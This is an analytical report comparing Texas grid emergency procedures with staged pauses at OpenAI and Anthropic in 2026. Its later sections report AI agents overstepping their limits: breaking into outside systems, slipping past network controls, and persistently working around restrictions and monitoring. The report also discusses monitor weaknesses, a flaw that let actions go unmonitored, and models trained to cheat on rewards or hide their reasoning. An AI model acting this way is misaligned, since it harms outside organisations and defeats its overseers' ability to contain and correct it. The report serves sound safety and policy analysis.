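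The same loss would be more serious in Texas because its grid is much smaller. With 300,000 megawatt-seconds of energy in its spinning machines, a loss of 3,800 MW of demand would initially raise frequency by:

(3,800 × 60) / (2 × 300,000) = 0.38 Hz per second

Governors would take a few seconds to slow the rise in frequency, and high frequency can make power plants trip. During a shortage, the sudden loss of demand might at first help, but operators cannot plan around it because it comes without warning. If utilities were already carrying out a large cut, the two together could push frequency too high.

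NERC examined 26 smaller events of this kind on ERCOT's grid between January 2023 and September 2025, according to *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026). Demand from cryptocurrency mines fell by 17 to 95 percent within milliseconds of a fault that the grid had cleared normally.

### From voluntary advice to mandatory standards

In September 2025 NERC issued an advisory "Level 2" alert to the industry, on a scale unrelated to the Energy Emergency Alert levels. The replies showed that companies generally lacked adequate procedures for data centres and similar sites. On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a "Level 3" alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), which set out seven "essential actions". These included modelling such sites separately from other industry, testing them before they enter service and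 giving control rooms a direct way to send them instructions.

Companies had to report on their progress by 3 August but faced no penalty for failing to act. The alert also went to utilities and grid operators rather than to the data centres, which were not yet subject to NERC's standards. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), some of the disturbances it had observed developed within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

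Six days before the July 2026 event, FERC ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards by 31 December because it wanted more certainty than NERC's voluntary timetable gave (*Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)*, 2026). Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the proposed standards then passed their final industry ballot. They would cover sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above. In May, NERC's draft criteria for registering such sites had set lower thresholds of 20 MW and 60 kilovolts.

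Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November. According to PJM, this first phase will not require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances, and NERC expects to add that requirement in 2027. PJM proposed its own version in November without waiting for the national one.

### Emergency orders on backup generators

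The federal government first let ERCOT call on data centres' backup generators during the storm of January 2026. ERCOT applied on 24 January, and the Department of Energy issued an order the same day and amended it the next. Under ERCOT's *Notice of U.S. Department of Energy Section 202(c) Order Affecting Certain Customers* (2026), ERCOT could email data centres and other large customers to require them to switch to backup power. It could do this before or during EEA 3, once it had used its other market services. Hospitals, water works and other critical sites were exempt.

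The order covered data centres that the department had identified to ERCOT, and others could opt in. Unlike much of Senate Bill 6, it applied to existing sites as well as new ones. It also let generators exceed federal pollution limits, according to ERCOT's *January 24 and 25, 2026, DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026). Customers that moved to backup power could still be disconnected if ERCOT later ordered load shedding.

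The department issued similar orders for PJM and Duke Energy. Wittenberg (2026) reports in *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* that these orders put grid reliability ahead of air pollution rules and could expose nearby communities to dangerous diesel emissions. The benefit would be spread across the whole grid. According to Bisnow's *US Lets Grids Tap Data Centers for Power*, neither ERCOT nor PJM asked data centres to run their generators, so the storm did not test how quickly they would have responded. The Texas order expired on 27 January.

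PJM received another such order for 13 to 16 October 2026, when warm weather coincided with plant maintenance. T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’* gives the administration's estimate that more than 35,000 MW of backup generation is going unused. That is more than the whole 2021 cut in Texas, but it is spread across the country.

### Why other regions cannot simply copy Texas

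PJM had also proposed a permanent arrangement that would let large sites connect without new power supplies to match if they agreed to reduce demand ahead of an emergency. FERC rejected this on 9 October 2026. The commission found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared to discriminate against large customers (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). It did approve a registry of sites that use 50 MW or more.

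FERC objected mainly over who should decide which customers lose power first. Commissioner David Rosner said that data centres without critical functions should be cut before ordinary customers, but that state regulators should set the order. FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* also quotes him as saying that operators should first exhaust voluntary demand response. Texas could settle the matter with one law because ERCOT's grid lies within a single state and mostly outside federal regulation, while PJM would need rules from 13 states and Washington, D.C.

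In November PJM took a different approach and proposed several new options for large sites, including a "non-firm" transmission service. It has asked for the new services to take effect on 16 March 2027. Five other regional operators also filed plans for large customers. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) finds that the plans differ on who pays for new lines, when operators may cut a site's supply and whether the site must bring its own power.

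## What the Texas case shows about restricting AI in stages

Texas can make a data centre draw less power, but it has no authority over what the computers inside do. So far, AI developers have mostly decided for themselves when to limit their systems. In 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each halted parts of their work on new models several times while other parts continued. These were staged restrictions, which partially limit the training, deployment or use of AI systems and can be tightened step by step.

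### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's first step applied to one model, built to work unattended for long periods. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitored trial with limited internal access to the model. Earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get around it. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier episodes, the new monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones it missed to be minor.

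The next restrictions followed an incident in July. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that use software tools on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published by OpenAI, OpenAI immediately halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for successful results. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

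OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On 7 August it decided that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

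On 20 September an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network controls and reached an outside chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and there was confusion about whether to stop it, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Staff eventually stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models.

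### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic restricted certain kinds of work rather than whole models. OpenAI's July disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, and it found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the access to a misconfigured environment at an outside testing partner. The company paused external cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. For several weeks it also stopped running unreleased models in its higher-risk training environments, which are simulated tasks that models practise on.

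The table compares how quickly each company acted and what it required before resuming.

| Restriction | Time from detection to action | Condition for resuming | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: access to one long-running model | No figure | New tests and whole-session monitoring | Limited access back several weeks before 20 July |
| OpenAI: training of the latest models | No figure | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Two-week pause |
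| OpenAI: largest planned training run | No figure | New safety and security requirements in place | Restarted 28 August |
| OpenAI: all training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | About 2.5 hours to stop the first run; the wider pause came later | Gap closed and further attempts to break containment | Resumed 1 October |
| Anthropic: external cyber tests | No figure | Partners follow new security practices | Resumed by 31 August |
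| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | No figure | New automatic detector, with manual review for some | Mostly resumed by 31 August |

Only the September run has a precise response time. That time is counted from when a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, so the agent was active for longer. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

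### What changed after September

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's count of 11 days. OpenAI counted from the day of the incident, so the wider pause was probably somewhat shorter.

Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found routes to the live internet and ways to communicate between systems that were supposed to be isolated, and OpenAI fixed the flaws. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, using stored copies of web pages instead.

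OpenAI also introduced a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* says each job has an identifier, and the computers running the model check whether that job still has permission to continue. A job that loses permission may keep running but receives no more output from the model.

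OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's development into research, use by employees and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The company cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

### What the law provides

Few laws set out partial measures for an AI emergency. Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article has no numerical triggers and no set order for using these measures.

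California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, but it does not give the state a series of limits to impose. OpenAI has called for changes that would require developers to monitor advanced models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. Monitoring would help detect a problem, but each developer would still choose how to respond.

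OpenAI's own rule from August is the nearest thing to an emergency procedure. If its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity.

### Matching the response to the speed of the problem

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes written, evidence-based arguments about risk before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues, and mentions aviation and nuclear power as models. The comparisons with the Texas grid below are this report's own, not findings from published research.

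ERCOT's first two orders, for 1,000 MW each, were too small for a grid losing plants at about 2,000 MW an hour. An AI company can fall behind in a similar way if agents act faster than staff can review them. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system surfacing a concern, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to decide. A rough measure of the exposure is:

actions before the stop = number of agents × actions per minute × minutes of delay

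The table assumes three actions a minute.

| Delay | One agent | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds, Control Room's limit | About 2 | 1,750 |
| 60 minutes, for the alert and the decision | 180 | 180,000 |
| 2.5 hours, as in September | 450 | 450,000 |

The formula counts all actions equally, though one break-in can do more damage than thousands of harmless steps. But it shows that a procedure fast enough for one agent can be far too slow for a thousand. After the July incident, OpenAI similarly called for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

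A restriction should also be broader when more systems share a weakness. In September the weakness was in a network control that other runs might also have relied on, so stopping one run may have left others exposed. It would have been safer to immediately stop every run that depended on the control and then work out which could resume.

### Skipping steps

ERCOT's rules allow it to skip levels, and in September 2023 it declared EEA 2 without passing through EEA 1. A developer that finds a released model attacking other people's computers should likewise be able to withdraw it immediately, without first trying smaller limits.

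Going step by step makes more sense when lifting a restriction. After the July incident, OpenAI restored a limited way for models to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately. It applies the same principle in its new safety reviews of models moving towards release.

A company that is free to skip useless steps could also misuse that freedom to avoid expensive ones. ERCOT had to declare EEA 3 once it could no longer keep its minimum reserve. An AI company's plan would need a similar point at which managers must act, even if they can choose to act sooner.

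### Protecting the automatic backstop

At EEA 2, ERCOT disconnected industrial customers who would otherwise have dropped off automatically if frequency fell further, so they were no longer available as an automatic backup. Software that stops an AI agent isn't used up in this way, but it can lose its value in other ways.

Training a model against its own monitor may teach it to avoid detection rather than to behave better. Anthropic modified the detector in its training environments to reduce this risk. It also tries not to train a model on the model's own written reasoning, because that could teach the model to hide what it is doing, but it found that some runs had done so by accident. A developer could protect its backstop by keeping at least one monitor entirely separate from training.

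Monitoring also depends on people's attention, which false alarms can wear down. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments, leaving those environments in use for longer. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company short of computing power might be tempted to use some of that for training.

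Control Room usefully resembles an underfrequency relay in that it is designed to stop model output if Control Room itself fails. But a relay acts whenever frequency reaches a set value, while Control Room needs an instruction from a person or a monitor. The 35-second limit does not help if the monitor misses the problem. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified this.

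### Knowing what a restriction switches off

Some of the power cuts in Texas affected gas facilities that supplied power plants. An AI company can create a similar problem by stopping the research it needs to make its models safe. In August, OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work (research on making AI systems behave as people intend) to its more secure systems, which suggests that its restrictions had interrupted some of that work. When Anthropic paused cyber testing, it likewise lost a source of information about how dangerous its unreleased models were.

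One condition for ending OpenAI's September pause was further testing of the company's containment, but the agents that did the testing needed to use tools, and the pause had stopped tool use. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* states that the company tested the boundaries with its strongest models, so it presumably made an exception for them.

Stopping a model that is already in public use could affect many more people. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models completely, but also to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

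This lesson probably transfers best. OpenAI can already identify each of its own research jobs through Control Room and could decide in advance which to protect. It is much harder to know which outside customers depend on a model for something vital, just as ERCOT did not know which circuits supplied gas equipment.

### Rehearsing the stop

Texas utilities had plans for rotating outages, but they assumed much smaller emergencies than the one in 2021. OpenAI had a procedure for stopping a suspicious run, but stopping one in September took about five times as long as the 30 minutes its August rule allowed for the most serious alerts. The confusion over whether to stop the run suggests practice might have helped as much as better software.

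The tests in which agents tried to escape mainly checked the technical barriers. They would not necessarily prepare a researcher on a night shift to stop an expensive training run when the automatic system has failed. A more useful drill would disable the automatic stop without warning and measure how long staff took to stop the run by hand. According to CIOL, OpenAI has not published independent test results for Control Room or said how often it has used the system to stop a job.

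Outside partners need to take part too, since the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July happened in a partner's environment. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to have a model try to escape before they begin a cyber evaluation. The partner tells the model to stop and report if it succeeds, and staff supervise it closely. This resembles a control-room exercise because the people who would have to stop the model are present. But a model that follows the instruction to stop in a drill may behave differently during a difficult task.

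### Deciding when to resume

ERCOT stayed at EEA 3 for 33 hours after ordering that the last customers be reconnected, which led to a dispute over billions of dollars. AI companies are more likely to face pressure to resume too soon, because a pause can delay a product while competitors continue.

Anthropic's clearest exit conditions date from before the July incidents. In April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual job. It also froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged problems in more than 10 percent of the environments in use and allowed those back only once they were fixed.

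OpenAI stated two conditions for ending its September pause, but it also decided whether it had met them. It has been less specific about when it will end the ban on live internet access during training. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI will keep the ban until its safeguards improve, without specifying the improvements.

Most of these conditions show only that engineers have completed a repair. ERCOT's 3,000 MW condition for returning to normal transmission limits measured the grid itself. The closest equivalent in AI is a test of how a model behaves. In OpenAI's simulated tests based on the July incident, its GPT-5.6 Sol model tried to reach forbidden targets 56 percent of the time, while Astra never did.

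A perfect score is encouraging, but its value depends on the number of tests. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate *p* still compatible with that result, at 95 percent confidence, is roughly:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 100 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3 percent, which would mean about 300 failures in 10,000 runs. This calculation applies only if real tasks resemble the tests, and the July incidents happened partly because the real tasks were different.

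### Evidence that takes weeks to interpret

ERCOT could read the grid's frequency at any moment, and its engineers agreed on what a drop meant. AI companies have no comparable measure of whether a model is safe. OpenAI took 25 days to go from suspecting that Astra had reached the Critical level to concluding that it had.

Anthropic's evidence was even harder to interpret. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not alert it to misalignment as severe as the July incidents revealed. On 31 August, a month after disclosing the incidents, it was still investigating whether the models had known they were on the real internet. The models had been told that their environments were simulated, and they may have interpreted evidence to the contrary in a way that let them keep believing it.

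The companies also disagreed about how they should respond to the evidence. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August, Anthropic maintained it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. By then, OpenAI had paused some training. About two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused some training, though more narrowly than OpenAI.

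These positions may not conflict, because Anthropic paused certain training environments rather than all of a model's training. But grid operators looking at the same frequency would rarely disagree this much. A scale that gave a model's alignment as a single number would therefore be falsely precise, as even ERCOT's reserve figures were.

Companies can get clearer triggers by using events instead. For example, a reliable record of network traffic can usually show whether a model reached a forbidden network. But such a trigger works only after a barrier has failed. OpenAI restricted work on Astra while the evidence was still preliminary, which is closer to SPP's practice of declaring an alert on a forecast. Restrictions that cause little disruption are worth imposing on suspicion if proof takes weeks.

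### Systems that look for a way around

Disconnecting 1,000 MW of demand relieves a grid by about 1,000 MW, but a restriction on an AI agent may achieve less than it appears to, because the agent can try other ways to finish its task. OpenAI's long-running model did this repeatedly, and the agent in September tried an indirect route after OpenAI's controls blocked a direct one. If restrictions are small and added one at a time, a persistent agent could try to work around each of them.

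This also makes it harder to decide when to lift a restriction. OpenAI concedes that test conditions never perfectly match actual use. A model that behaves well without internet access has had no chance to misuse it, so its record is weak evidence of how it would behave once access was restored.

Anthropic studied one possible cause by training a model on 80 flawed environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model attacked computer systems outside its assigned task, tampered with how its success was measured, and repeatedly tried to get around monitoring. The company's publicly available models did not misbehave as much in the cybersecurity simulations.

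The experiment is good evidence that faulty training can produce this behaviour, and it gives developers a practical way to reduce it. It does not establish that the models in the real incidents wanted to avoid being restricted, as they appear to have been pursuing their assigned tasks. Texas still differed in an important way, because ERCOT never had to worry that a neighbourhood would find another way to draw power after a utility disconnected it.

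### Who can give the order

ERCOT's orders bound 17 transmission operators, each responsible for a fixed share of the power cuts, while OpenAI's pauses applied only to OpenAI. A system like ERCOT's for AI developers might limit the computing power each could use for training, but no regulator has the authority to impose such limits worldwide, and someone would have to check that companies complied.

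In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's argument was about what would happen if one developer paused while others continued. In August, the company called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing".

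The argument against a long pause in developing more capable models has some force, since a less careful competitor could take the lead. It is much weaker against a short pause to repair a faulty test environment, because agents that can escape endanger outsiders regardless of what other companies do, and OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days at most.

An AI company has more direct control over its own systems than ERCOT had over the Texas grid. ERCOT's orders took ten minutes or more to have their full effect, while OpenAI says Control Room takes at most 35 seconds. A developer loses that control once it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Other people can then run copies on their own computers, and the developer cannot stop them.

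### Graded limits or an immediate stop

The alert levels are meant to prevent a total shutdown of the grid, after which Texas might have needed days or weeks to restart it. Shutting down an AI training run, by contrast, may be the safest option available. The developer loses time and money, but nobody loses heating, and training can often resume from a saved copy. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training after seeing signs that a model was learning to cheat, then continued from an earlier version.

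OpenAI makes the main published case for proceeding in stages. It argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so developers need to observe limited use and be ready to pause. Partial measures are also cheaper, so managers may be more willing to use them before the evidence is conclusive, and such measures can allow safety research to continue.

An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" considered it a good sign that the company had withdrawn a popular internal system for further testing, even though this slowed its work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the remark in his newsletter thezvi, is more critical. He writes that a company that only fixes each new fault as it appears is "sitting on a time bomb," though he accepts that gradual development can work if it uncovers the underlying problem.

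OpenAI's record partly supports his objection. The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August under stricter requirements, and 23 days later an agent in training got past its network restrictions. But the September incident was much less serious than the break-in at Hugging Face, and this time a monitor raised an alert. So OpenAI's measures seem to have reduced the danger without solving the problem that caused it.

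The choice also depends on how bad an accident could be. A full stop is worth its cost if:

reduction in the chance of an accident > cost of stopping / cost of the accident

A pause that costs $100 million is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $10 billion accident by more than one percentage point. For ERCOT's first order on 15 February 2021, the losses from the order and from the grid collapse it was meant to prevent could at least be estimated in undelivered electricity. Experts disagree far more about how much harm an AI accident would do. Someone who expects a break-in whose damage engineers can repair may reasonably prefer graded limits, while someone who thinks a single escape could lead to a permanent loss of control will want to stop at a much lower probability of an accident.

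When a shared safeguard has failed, it is better to stop training and testing immediately, because stopping usually causes only modest disruption and the extent of the danger is unknown. The case for graded limits is stronger once people depend on a model. A developer could first remove the model's internet access or its ability to run code but let it keep answering questions. If the model could still cause serious harm, the developer would have to withdraw it completely and help the customers who relied on it.
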